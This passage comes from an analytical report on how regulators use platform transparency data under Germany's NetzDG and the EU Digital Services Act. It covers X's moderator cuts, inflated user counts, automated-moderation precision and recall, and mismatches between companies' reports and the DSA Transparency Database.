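The office had less to prove for a defective report, which required none of the work involved in a user's case. In a user's case, its lawyers assessed the post under every criminal provision that might apply and weighed freedom of expression. Most of the posts were doubtful cases. If a post was unlawful, the lawyers looked for similar ones that might reveal systemic failure. By the time of Friehe's statement in June 2020, the office had never got as far as seeking the court ruling required for a fine in such a case.

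In October 2022 the office fined the company behind Telegram, a messaging service that isn't among the networks the federal government lists as having published reports for 2018 and 2019. Of the €5.125 million fine, €4.25 million was for lacking a lawful way to submit complaints and €875,000 was for naming nobody in Germany to receive legal documents. Officials could establish both failings by looking at the service. Friehe had explained that staff tested complaint routes on several devices, because the menus differed between phones and computers and often changed. Delivering letters to companies outside Europe that had named no representative was harder. A company that ignores a regulator may also ignore its duty to report, so a regulator that relies on reports would learn least about uncooperative networks.

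The case against Twitter came closer to the act's main purpose. In April 2023 the office opened proceedings on suspicion that Twitter was systematically failing to deal with complaints. Its evidence was a group of posts, published over about four months, that made similar defamatory attacks on the same person. Users had reported them to the office after Twitter left them up. One missed post could be a mistake, but a series of near-identical ones suggested a fault in how Twitter handled complaints. Twitter's half-yearly totals could not have revealed this pattern, because a few posts would not stand out among hundreds of thousands of complaints, and the totals did not separate unlawful posts wrongly left up from lawful ones. The office still had to hear Twitter and ask the Bonn court to rule on the posts before it could impose a fine. Less than five months after the case began, the DSA took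 precedence over NetzDG for the largest platforms.

### The 2021 amendments and the end of the act

Germany's 2021 amendments to the NetzDG were meant to make the reports more informative and easier to compare, according to the government's bill in the Deutscher Bundestag. Networks had to describe any software they used to detect posts for removal, including its training data and how they checked its results. They also had to state how far they had given researchers access. Meta (2023) quoted these requirements in its January 2023 report and responded by describing how it combined software with human review. A description of the checking process helps a regulator prepare questions, but the office needed the results of the checks to know how often the software was wrong.

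The amendments also gave users a right to have a network reconsider its decision to remove a post or leave it up. Networks had to report the number of these objections and their outcomes. *Transparency reports*, an article by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, examined the first reports due to contain these figures and found none in Twitter's. Like appeal figures elsewhere, the new numbers covered only users who objected. They were still an improvement, because they included complaints that a network had wrongly rejected as well as posts it had wrongly removed.

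The changes most useful to the regulator were outside the reporting rules. Before the amendments, the office could only impose fines, and every contact with a network followed the formal rules for questioning an accused party. The amendments allowed it to order a network to correct a fault. They also allowed it to demand information, so it could ask a company about an odd figure or request its number of registered users in Germany, which the office had previously pieced together from press reports and other public sources.

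Google and Meta challenged a new, separate duty to send certain reported posts and the users' data to the federal police. The administrative court in Cologne held that the duty breached EU law and did not apply to the two companies for the time being, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The dispute left the half-yearly transparency reports in place.

Complaining under NetzDG still took effort on Twitter, even though the network had put the option in its ordinary menu. In its report for the first half of 2023, Twitter (2023) described asking complainants to name the criminal provision they thought relevant and to sign a statement that their complaint was accurate. In May 2024 Germany repealed most of the act and adapted its law to the DSA. Notice figures under the DSA also depend on how easily users can find and complete a form. In April 2024 the European Commission had opened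 proceedings against Meta, partly over its mechanism for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram (Das NETTZ, 2025).

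## The half-yearly reports required by the Digital Services Act

The DSA's reporting duties are in three articles. Article 15 requires nearly all online intermediaries to report orders from national authorities, users' notices of illegal content, moderation on their own initiative, complaints about their decisions, and their use of automated tools, including indicators of the tools' accuracy. Article 24 also requires online platforms to report their user numbers, the disputes users take to out-of-court settlement bodies, and how often they suspend people for misusing the service. Article 42 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, which must report every six months. They must also report the number of moderators for each official EU language, those moderators' qualifications and training, the accuracy of automated tools in each language, and the number of users in each country.

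Davy traced much of this list to a questionnaire in the European Commission's public consultation in the summer of 2020, which asked companies with voluntary reports which metrics they included. The answer options closely match the moderation figures in the final law. Some companies, including Facebook, suggested other ways of choosing metrics, apparently with little effect. The match doesn't prove that the drafters copied the questionnaire, since almost any report on moderation would count removals and complaints. But Davy found no sign that they had first asked what the reports were for and then chosen figures to serve that purpose.

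The staffing figures are an exception. *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?* (Zornetta, 2024) compared the reports of 19 very large services before and after the DSA's duties began. Before then, companies referred only vaguely, if at all, to how many people moderated content, and outsiders learned more from leaks and lawsuits. The number of moderators by language was therefore largely new information outside Germany, and it led to the clearest case of the Commission using a reported figure.

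### X's moderators and the request of May 2024

In its first DSA report, in autumn 2023, X (formerly Twitter) reported having 2,294 moderators worldwide. All were proficient in English, 81 in German, 52 in French and only one in Dutch (DutchNews, *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team*, 2023).

X's second report, in spring 2024, showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% since October 2023 and the EU languages they covered from 11 to 7, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024). Kroet's *X urged to answer content moderation questions* lists the lost languages as Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish. On 8 May the Commission sent X a formal request for information about the cuts, giving it nine days to hand over details and internal documents on its moderation resources.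 The request also covered the risks of generative AI. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, so the staffing figures didn't start the case.

The DSA sets no minimum number of moderators, so the Commission could not have objected to X's second total on its own. But X had reported a higher total half a year earlier, so the Commission could ask about the fall. Both totals counted people, which requires no judgement about which posts break the rules. The fall was also relevant to the legal duty of very large platforms to act against risks such as the spread of illegal content, because Article 35 lists moderation resources among the things they may need to adapt. A fall in removals would have been much harder to interpret, since users might have broken the rules less often.

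Low moderator counts were common elsewhere. Kroet reported that in the first round of reports, Facebook had one moderator for Maltese and three for Estonian, while TikTok had none for Maltese and six for Estonian. Without an earlier count or a legal minimum for comparison, it is hard to tell whether three moderators are too few for Estonian, especially if software does much of the moderation.

X's totals were also less comparable than they looked. On 31 May 2024, two weeks after the deadline for its answers on staffing, X changed the staffing figures in the report that the Commission had questioned. It marked them as updated but gave no reason. The table takes the original figures from the Commission's description, the revised figures from X's *DSA Transparency Report* (2024), and the figures for the following six months from X's *DSA Transparency Report* for that period.

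| Report | Moderators | Change since October 2023 | EU languages with at least one moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,294 | | 11 |
| Spring 2024, as the Commission quoted it | Just over 1,835, by calculation | Almost −20% | 7 |
| Spring 2024, as X revised it on 31 May | 1,726 | −25% | 9 |
| April to September 2024 | 1,275 | −44% | 7 as a primary language, 12 including secondary languages |

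The revised report showed a larger staff cut but a smaller loss of languages. Bulgarian, Latvian and Polish were back, with one or two people each, while Dutch had dropped to zero. A change in how X counted staff may partly explain these changes. The first report must have counted people under every language they spoke, because all 2,294 appeared under English. In the revised report the rows add up to the total, so X counted each person once, under a primary language. A Dutch speaker who worked mainly in English would therefore no longer appear in the Dutch row, even if they still worked at X.

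None of these totals measured the workforce covered by Article 42, which is the staff dedicated to moderation "in respect of the service offered in the Union," as quoted in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). X gave a worldwide total and explained that its teams didn't work only on EU cases. The fall was a good reason to question X, but nobody could calculate from it how much moderation EU users had lost.

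X's public answer came within a week. Anna Zizola, its EU policy lead, told a conference that X had moved to more automation after a lengthy assessment and that automated tools were "more effective" than people. Kroet (2024), in *X seeks DSA compliance with auto content check, company says*, reported that Zizola rejected any suggestion of non-compliance. This could be true, and if it is, a falling headcount is a poor measure of how well a platform moderates. But the report gave no good way to check. The only indicators of accuracy in X's report were about appeals:

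| | Actions that users appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Actions reversed, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 1.5% | 17.07% | 0.26% |
| Manual | 7.22% | 9.26% | 0.67% |

Appeals against X's automated actions succeeded nearly twice as often as appeals against actions taken by people, but the share of all automated actions that X reversed was less than half the share for people's actions. Neither rate gives a fair comparison of accuracy, because about 93% of the automated actions were suspensions for spam and platform manipulation, and people who run spam accounts presumably seldom appeal. The rates also combined all languages, so readers couldn't tell from them whether software was replacing the missing Croatian moderators.

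The Commission has published no finding on whether X has enough moderators. Its preliminary findings of July 2024 concerned deceptive design, advertising and researchers' access to data, and it was still investigating illegal content (Slaughter and May, *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*). The €120 million fine of December 2025 covered the same three subjects (data.europa.eu). In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation to cover more of X's recommender systems (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The reported figure led the Commission to question X and became part of the evidence in an open case, but it hasn't yet helped to prove a breach. X cut its staff further despite the request.

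The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs also used the reports to compare moderation on the largest platforms, and *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used them to look for languages in which platforms had no moderators. The languages X had no moderators for made up an average of 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official. That share is more useful to a regulator than the number of such languages, because it gives an idea of how much of the conversation X's moderators couldn't read.

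### User numbers and the 45 million threshold

X had to report its moderators by language only because it has enough users to count as a very large platform, and companies calculate their user numbers themselves.

The DSA's definition of a user includes any person or business that posts or sees something on a platform, with or without an account. Platforms should count people only once if they use both the app and the website, and should leave out bots. But the law doesn't require them to track individuals, and without tracking it is hard to tell whether a phone and a laptop belong to the same person.

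In its spring 2024 report, X gave country figures that add up to 109.2 million users (64.0 million logged in and 45.2 million logged out), but an EU total of only 66.1 million. It attributed the difference to counting some logged-out people in several countries. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the 64.0 million logged-in users were all different people, only about 2.1 million others remain, and X would have had to count each of them in about 22 countries. More likely, most of the logged-out visitors were people X had already counted as logged in. Both totals put X above the threshold for the heavier duties, but for a smaller service, the choice of total could decide whether those duties apply.

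For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. That figure alone would qualify YouTube as a very large platform. Trujillo and colleagues compared it with a deliberately generous ceiling, adding the country's 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly foreign tourists to its residents. YouTube's figure was still 1.65 times the ceiling.

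Google complained in its report that the Commission had given no precise guidance on counting users. It also suggested that privacy limits on tracking people across devices might have led it to count some people more than once. That explanation is weak because the published figures covered signed-in users, whom Google can recognise on any device. In the same report, Google put the normal upper limit for a country's user count at its population plus its number of businesses, which for the Netherlands is 26.5 million.

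The error has no legal consequence for YouTube, which reported 479 million users across the EU and would be far above the threshold on any method. Google also had little to gain from it, since a company hoping to avoid the heavier duties would undercount. But LinkedIn reported 55.2 million users, and an overcount of less than a quarter would lift a service from just under the 45 million threshold to that level. Nothing suggests that LinkedIn made such an error. Still, if one of the world's largest technology companies can report 47 million users in the Netherlands, the Commission can't assume that a reported number is accurate enough to settle a close case.

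### Why the Commission imposed a template

Companies at first interpreted the DSA's required figures very differently. "Accuracy" had at least three meanings in the early reports that Zornetta compared. TikTok reported the share of removed videos and advertisements that it had not restored after an appeal, X reported the share of appeals that succeeded, and Google checked a sample of decisions. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 300 of them wrongly, and restores 20 after appeals, TikTok's method gives an accuracy of 98%, while checking a representative sample of the removals would show that only about 70% were correct.

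The staffing figures had similar problems. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* compared four companies' reports dated December 2024 to April 2025. It listed 3,110 Spanish-speaking, 2,088 Portuguese-speaking and 470 German-speaking reviewers at Meta, but many of the Spanish and Portuguese speakers also review posts from outside the EU. For Latvian, Meta had four reviewers, YouTube 11 and TikTok 22.

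The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) that it standardised the reports because inconsistent practices had made it hard to assess and compare companies' moderation. Since July 2025, very large platforms have collected their data for common half-yearly periods and published it in machine-readable files within two months of each period's end. After the first round, the Commission argued in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people could now easily compare how many decisions platforms made about scams, cyber violence or the protection of minors. It also said there that it expected to find mismatches between the reports and the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

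This argument is weaker when it comes to comparing volumes, because a common format makes two platforms' counts easier to find but not to interpret.

The new counting rules are more useful. The European Commission's template requires the total number of moderators in full-time equivalents, so two half-time moderators count as one. It also counts moderators under every language they speak at level B2 or above on the common European scale, roughly that of an independent speaker, so X could no longer change its reported language coverage by switching between primary and secondary languages.

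Companies can still correct a published report, but they must label the new version and keep all versions public for five years. If this rule had applied in May 2024, readers could have compared the staffing figures the Commission questioned with X's replacement figures.

The template's largest addition is its separate rows for the precision and recall of automated moderation. The regulation behind the template, adopted in November 2024, required both measures, and platforms published them in February 2026. Davy was therefore wrong to write in January 2026 that such metrics were unlikely to appear in the basic transparency reports because the law fixed the list of metrics and the regulation dealt only with format. The criticism remains fair for the years before the template, and for human moderators, whose error rates are still optional to report.

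Platforms must also report something close to prevalence, but in a written section of the template rather than as a number in a fixed row. They must give a measure of users' exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, such as its share of all views. Where applicable, they must also estimate how many people saw such content before the platform acted. This would help a regulator judge the harm that moderation failed to prevent. But because the section is free text, each company can choose its own measure, which again makes comparison difficult.

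At a workshop in October 2025, 30 lawyers, researchers, campaigners and regulators examined the reports that the DSA requires companies to publish. The resulting article, Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), described much of the reporting as box-ticking and called for common methods and reporting periods. But it also warned that a strict template could encourage generic answers and "cosmetic compliance." That danger is greater for descriptions of a platform's risks than for numbers. A company can't give a meaningful recall figure unless it knows which posts it should test.

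### The first comparable accuracy figures

Trujillo and colleagues published the first study of the new reports in May 2026. They examined Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube for the second half of 2025, checking whether each had followed the Commission's instructions and whether its reports agreed with its entries in the EU database. They had no posts to review themselves. The accuracy, precision and recall below are the companies' own figures, and the last column is calculated from those three.

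| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of tested posts that broke the rules, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
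| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

Facebook's row shows how software can have near-perfect accuracy but mediocre recall. If users publish a million posts and 10,000 of them break the rules, a recall of 0.52 means that Facebook's software correctly removes 5,200 of those and misses 4,800. A precision of 0.96 means that 96% of the posts it removes break the rules, so it removes about 5,417 in total, about 217 of them wrongly. The missed posts and wrong removals add up to about 5,017 mistakes in a million decisions, which is an accuracy of 99.5%.

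A platform that removed nothing would score 99.0% on the same posts, only half a percentage point less than a system that catches more than half of the violations.

The general relationship is:

*Accuracy* = 1 − *v* × [(1 − *recall*) + *recall* × (1 − *precision*) ÷ *precision*]

Here *v* is the share of posts that break the rules, and the term in square brackets is the number of mistakes per rule-breaking post, which is about 0.5 for Facebook. If 10% of posts broke the rules, Facebook's accuracy would be about 95%. At 1% it would be 99.5%, and at 0.1% it would be 99.95%. Accuracy can therefore rise because users behave better, even if the software gets no better at finding violations.

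The last column of the table gives *v*, found by solving the same formula with the three published figures. The results are rough because several companies rounded to two decimal places, but the differences are far too large for rounding to explain. Facebook's and YouTube's figures fit a test on ordinary posts, where violations are rare. TikTok's fit a test in which about 96% of the posts broke the rules, which could happen if TikTok tested mainly posts that its software had already flagged.

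TikTok's recall of 0.938 and Facebook's 0.52 can't be compared if one platform measured recall only on posts its software had flagged and the other used a wider sample. Measuring recall on flagged posts leaves out every violation the software did not flag, and those are the ones a regulator would most want to know about. Facebook may have scored lower only because it used the harder test.

Snapchat's reported accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same set of decisions. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 0.90 whatever the share of violations, but Snapchat reported 0.84. It may have averaged results from several systems, which can produce combinations of figures that no single system could have. Other platforms may have done the same, in which case the calculated shares in their rows don't describe any real sample either.

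The European Commission's instructions are partly responsible. The Commission asks for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content," although recall also depends on violations that are still up, and it doesn't specify which posts to test. Companies must describe their method in the written part of the report, so a regulator can at least see what they chose and ask them to justify it.

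YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for users' content is the figure that most needs explaining. Taken literally, it means that YouTube's software catches 15 of every 10,000 violations. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its rules for users' content. If software carried out half of them with the precision YouTube reported, a recall of 0.0015 would imply about 8.6 billion rule-breaking posts in six months, or 18 for every monthly user in the EU, which is hard to believe. YouTube may be counting violations as missed when software flags them but a person makes the final decision, or it may have made an error. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube had given ranges for some automation figures where the template asks for averages.

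Recall for advertisements was 0.9996. The calculated shares of violations, about 1% and 59%, suggest that YouTube tested the two systems on very different material, so the contrast in recall isn't proof that it polices advertisers far better than users.

A full breakdown by language might have shown whether X's software could replace its missing moderators, but X gave figures for only seven of the 24 official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content, which is reasonable for a service built around pictures. The gap is more serious for X, because most of its posts are text and its EU policy lead had defended the staff cuts by pointing to automation.

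X's new staffing table also mistakenly listed slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report against the template's rules before publication. Such a check could have rejected X's total and Snapchat's impossible accuracy figure. It couldn't have verified whether Facebook really catches 52% of violations, because that would require people to review a sample of posts that Facebook hadn't chosen.

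## The EU database of individual moderation decisions

The EU also collects a record of each restriction that platforms impose, which regulators can compare with the half-yearly totals. Whenever a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the affected user a statement of reasons that explains what it did and why. Article 24 requires it to send a copy, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, a public website that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Eight social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. Most came from Facebook (184 million), TikTok (169 million) and Pinterest (169 million), while X and LinkedIn filed about 200,000 each.

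### How a platform files a statement

A platform first registers with the authority that oversees the DSA in its home country and tests its submissions in a trial version of the database. It can then submit statements through an online form or have its software send up to 100 at a time. The table summarises the fields listed in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the database's technical documentation.

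| Status | Fields |
|---|---|
| Always compulsory | At least one restriction, on visibility, payments, the service or the account; the facts behind the decision; whether the content was illegal or broke the platform's terms; type of content; one of 16 categories, such as scams or self-harm; countries covered; dates of the content and the decision; what prompted the decision; whether software detected the content; whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated |
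| Compulsory depending on the ground | For illegal content, the law and an explanation; for other content, the contract term and an explanation |
| Optional | Language of the content; a more specific keyword, such as phishing; whether content that broke the platform's terms was also illegal |
| No field | The content itself; whether the user appealed; whether the decision was right or the platform later reversed it |

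The database automatically rejects a statement if a compulsory field is blank or invalid, and one faulty statement blocks the whole batch. But the software can't verify that a valid answer, such as "not automated" in the automation field, is true.

Without the content, outsiders have to rely on the platform's explanation, which is often a stock phrase. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million statements that 16 very large platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. Facebook used two sentences to describe the facts of its decisions, one for content and one for accounts, and in both it said only that the item "was determined to violate terms of use." It always cited the same section of its terms of service. Google Shopping, which filed more than half of the statements, used one standard paragraph in 99.5% of them. A user who wants to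 appeal learns little from such an explanation, and a regulator can't judge from it whether the platform was right.

Even if the database included the content, it would show only some of a platform's mistakes. It covers only restrictions, so a platform files nothing when it rejects a valid complaint or overlooks an illegal post. A regulator who obtained the posts behind a random sample of statements could estimate what share of restrictions were correct (precision), but not what share of the posts that should have been restricted actually were (recall).

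### The first months of records

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months. TikTok had filed more than 350 times as many statements per user as X. Nearly half of all statements fell under "scope of platform service," a catch-all category that included nudity, banned goods and age limits. The Commission has since replaced it with "other violation of provider's terms and conditions," which makes it clearer that the category is a catch-all.

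The gap between TikTok and X could mean that TikTok had more rule-breaking content, that it moderated more strictly or that X wasn't filing everything. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found good evidence for the last explanation. They compared 353 million statements from the first 100 days (an early version of the study covered 195 million) with the platforms' transparency reports. X had reported about 2.05 million moderation actions in 54 days but filed only 466,400 statements in 100 days. If X had filed statements at the rate implied by its report, TikTok would have filed roughly 40 times as many as X, rather than 350 times as many.

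X's statements in the database also contradicted its transparency report about the use of automation. X marked every decision in the database as fully manual, but its report attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automated means. X also stated in the database that it made every decision on the day the content appeared, and that 99.8% of the content was "synthetic media," a label meant for material such as AI-generated images. Human moderators could hardly have handled every case the same day, so the error is probably in the database.

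Other platforms had similar problems. Meta reported that software had removed 94% of the posts taken down on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, but marked none of its decisions in the database as fully automated. It labelled nearly all of them partly automated, perhaps because its staff check samples of the software's work afterwards. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci reject that reading, and they seem right, since a later check doesn't mean that a person took part in the original decision. TikTok's mismatch went the other way, with 45% of removals automated according to its report and 95% according to the database, although the two periods only partly overlapped.

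Researchers can also misread accurate records. Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms took an average of 458 days to act on content posted before the database opened but only 3.9 days on content posted afterwards, and described this as a significant speed-up. But all the statements in their sample date from late November 2023, so the newer content was at most about two months old when a platform acted on it. The average would have been much lower for newer content even if moderation hadn't changed.

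In the same early period, 99.8% of the statements cited a breach of the platform's own terms rather than illegality. Platforms usually check their own rules first, as they did under NetzDG, so this figure doesn't show that illegal content was rare. Platforms could use an optional field to mark content as also illegal, but of the eight social media platforms, only Snapchat did. None of the eight filled in the language field, so the Commission couldn't use the database to check whether X was neglecting posts in the languages its moderators no longer covered.

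### Reports compared with records

In July 2025 the Commission aligned the database's categories with its new template for transparency reports, which made the database and the reports easier to compare. A 2026 study by Trujillo and colleagues compared them for the second half of 2025. In the table, own-initiative actions are those a platform took under its own terms without an outside notice. Notice-based actions followed a notice of illegal content submitted under Article 16 of the DSA.

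| Platform | Own-initiative: report | Own-initiative: database | Notice-based: report | Notice-based: database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| Instagram | 55.92 million | 53.09 million | 89,275 | 81,599 |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million | 484 | 24,570 |
| Pinterest | 184.34 million | 168.57 million | 1,362 | 335 |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
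| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million | 95,993 | 59,412 |
| X | 20.87 million | None | 388,095 | None |
| YouTube, users' content | 29.95 million | 0.17 million | 418,761 | 210,933 |

YouTube's notice-based figures cover the whole service. The table leaves out its own-initiative actions against advertisements, which numbered 48 million in the report and 49 million in the database.

Trujillo and colleagues measured each gap by dividing the report's count by the database's count and taking the natural logarithm. For Snapchat's notice-based actions, this gives

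ln(2,961 ÷ 1,755,538) = −6.385

A score of zero would mean that the counts agree. A negative score means that the database count is higher, and a positive score means that the report count is higher. Because the score is a logarithm, a count twice as large and a count half as large get scores of the same size with opposite signs. Snapchat's score means that it filed about 593 notice-based statements in the database for every such action in its report. LinkedIn's score of +3.3 for own-initiative actions means that its report had about 27 times as many as the database.

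However, the score is undefined when one of the counts is zero, so X has no score, although its mismatch is the most complete. The score also doesn't show how many actions are involved. TikTok's own-initiative gap scores only +0.425 but amounts to about 90 million actions without a matching statement, more than the gaps for LinkedIn, Snapchat, X and YouTube's user content combined.

Some of the differences may come from labelling. Snapchat may have filed many decisions as notice-based but counted them as own-initiative in its report. But Snapchat filed only 2.45 million statements in total, so at least 17 million of the actions it reported have no statement. X filed about 220,000 statements that it attributed to unspecified notifications. Even if all of them were responses to Article 16 notices, they would cover only 57% of the notice-based actions in X's report and none of its 20.87 million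 own-initiative actions.

X may also have had a lawful reason to omit some of the missing statements. The DSA doesn't require a statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content," which includes much ordinary spam. In 2024 most of X's automated actions were against spam and platform manipulation, so the exemption could account for a large part of its gap. It is less likely to excuse X from filing any own-initiative statements at all. A regulator can't tell from the two counts which omissions were lawful, but it can use them to ask X a precise question.

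Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest show that the task is manageable, since their own-initiative counts differ by less than 10%. X appears able to keep good records too. Trujillo and colleagues gave its transparency report 4.67 out of 5 for quality, tied with Facebook's and Instagram's for the highest score, but gave its database filings the minimum of 1. They suspect that separate teams prepare the two. X was still marking nearly all its decisions as manual more than two years after Drolsbach and Pröllochs pointed this out. It was also filing about 1,200 statements a day, down from about 4,700 in the database's first 100 days.

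### Filing delays

The DSA requires platforms to file their moderation decisions "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. In the second half of 2025, LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed on the day of the decision and YouTube a day later. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and on 36 days it filed nothing. X's median delay was 30.9 days, and it filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period.

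Late filing explains some of the mismatches, because a statement for a December decision may not arrive until January. But TikTok's delay was only about a tenth of the six-month period, while its shortfall in own-initiative statements was about a third.

A regulator could prove lateness more easily than most other failings, because the database records when each statement arrives and only the date of the decision comes from the platform. The regulator would still have to argue that a month is an undue delay, but could point out that other large platforms file within a day. Prompt filing does not guarantee complete filing, since Snapchat and LinkedIn were among the fastest and both left out of the database most of the actions they reported elsewhere.

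### Instagram's account terminations

Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, followed one platform over several periods. They compared the number of accounts Instagram reported terminating with the number in the database:

| Instagram's report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second (October 2023 to March 2024) | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
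| Third (April to September 2024) | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

The database had 5.4 million fewer terminations than Instagram's reports in the third period and 5.3 million more in the fourth. If Instagram had consistently failed to file one kind of termination, the database would have had the lower number every time. The definitions may differ, because Instagram's reports refer to account terminations while the database entries often refer to account restrictions, which could include temporary suspensions. That would explain the database's higher number in the fourth period but not its lower numbers in earlier periods.

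Sekwenz and colleagues also compared the figures with Instagram's 2024 systemic risk assessment, which describes the dangers the service creates, and with EY's independent audit. They report that Meta acknowledged in the assessment that its internal metrics and its DSA reporting didn't always align, which would mean Meta knew of the mismatch before outsiders measured it. They also report that EY noted Instagram had no fully standardised process for reconciling its reports with its database entries.

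The researchers had trouble connecting the risks in Instagram's risk assessment to actions in the database. They found no label matching election interference in Instagram's statements, although the database has a category for negative effects on civic discourse or elections. A regulator who wanted to know whether Instagram had acted on that risk would have had to ask the company.

### Whether the database serves its purpose

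In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) write that the database has three legal aims: to make moderation transparent, to let outsiders scrutinise decisions, and to monitor the spread of illegal content. They ran exploratory regressions on 3.52 billion statements from 20 months to see whether the data could answer questions about how severe restrictions were, when platforms classified content as illegal, and how fast they acted. They conclude that the database falls short of its aims because it lacks key data, is hard to use and relies on doubtful reporting. They blame both its design and the platforms, and recommend reconsidering the aims.

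The case is strongest for the third aim, monitoring the spread of illegal content. A regulator needs to know how much of that content stays up and how many people see it, and a database of restrictions contains neither figure. Better filing by the platforms wouldn't change this. The second aim is more achievable, but only if somebody can see the content behind the statements. The European Commission suggests that researchers request it under Article 40, which gives approved researchers access to platforms' data. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) describe that route as slow and restrictive in practice in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*.

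Charis Papaevangelou and Fabio Votta view the database more favourably in *Trading nuance for scale*. They accept that the data is inconsistent and lacks information on language, but argue that the database lets researchers and campaigners observe platforms' conduct in ways that weren't possible before. In their sample, platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any country-specific moderation. They also found that automated decisions tended to be faster and to apply more uniformly.

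The result on automation deserves less confidence because it depends on a field that X and Meta filled in implausibly. But Papaevangelou and Votta are right that outsiders could expose X's contradictory claims only because X had to describe its moderation twice. The database is most useful for this kind of comparison. If a company's two accounts of its moderation disagree, a regulator has reason to investigate even if it doesn't yet know the truth. Agreement, as in Facebook's roughly matching totals, shows that the company counts consistently but not that it removed the right posts.

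### The database in enforcement

Kaushal and colleagues point out that failing to file statements can itself breach the DSA, and both the Commission and national authorities can act on such a breach. This makes the database a promising basis for a case like the one Germany brought against Facebook over its complaint count.

There is little evidence that anyone has used it this way. Sekwenz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Commission's investigations of Instagram, TikTok, X and AliExpress had not disclosed specific breaches of the articles on transparency reports and statements of reasons. When the Commission fined X that December, the breaches didn't include X's filings. Tessa and colleagues link the proceedings against X, TikTok and Meta to compliance problems like those in the database, but the subjects they list, such as illegal content and addictive design, don't include false or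 missing statements. The Commission's case against X began while researchers were finding the first inconsistencies, but the timing alone doesn't show that the database contributed to the case.

Tessa and colleagues propose two checks that would make the database more useful to a regulator. One is to compare it routinely with the transparency reports, which the common format now makes much easier. The other is to obtain the moderated content from the platform, work out what each statement should have contained, and compare the result with what the platform filed. The second check would catch missing statements as well as false ones. They suggest using AI to classify the content, although its mistakes would also need checking.

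A smaller version could start from the database. Every statement carries an identifier unique within the platform, so the Commission could pick statements at random, with no input from the company, and demand the content behind them. If the platform had kept that content, reviewing about 2,400 items would be enough to estimate precision to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

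## Risk assessments, audits and the Commission's cases under the Digital Services Act

Every very large platform must produce a yearly systemic risk assessment, which describes the harm its service could do in the EU and what it does to prevent that harm. An outside auditor then checks whether the company complies with the DSA. Companies have been fined far more for bad assessments than for bad statistics. By 6 November 2026, the European Commission's list of enforcement actions included three fines totalling €870 million. Of this, €750 million came from fines on the marketplaces Temu and AliExpress. Both had assessed their risks badly, and AliExpress had also done too little about them.

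### The first assessments and audits

Article 34 of the DSA requires companies to consider four groups of risks: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and a mixed group that includes gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and users' mental well-being. Article 35 requires companies to take effective measures against these risks. Companies must also assess any new feature that could seriously affect these risks before launching it. Meta did this when it planned to replace fact-checking with notes written by users.

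The DSA doesn't define "systemic risk." In finance, the term means the danger that one bank's failure brings down the whole system, but it has no settled meaning for a video app. The Commission initially gave detailed guidance only on elections, so companies devised their own methods. Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, describes the resulting assessments as defensive, because companies knew that governments, litigants and campaigners would read them. Sullivan directs an industry body, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, but the point is plausible because a company that admits to a serious risk gives the regulator evidence against it.

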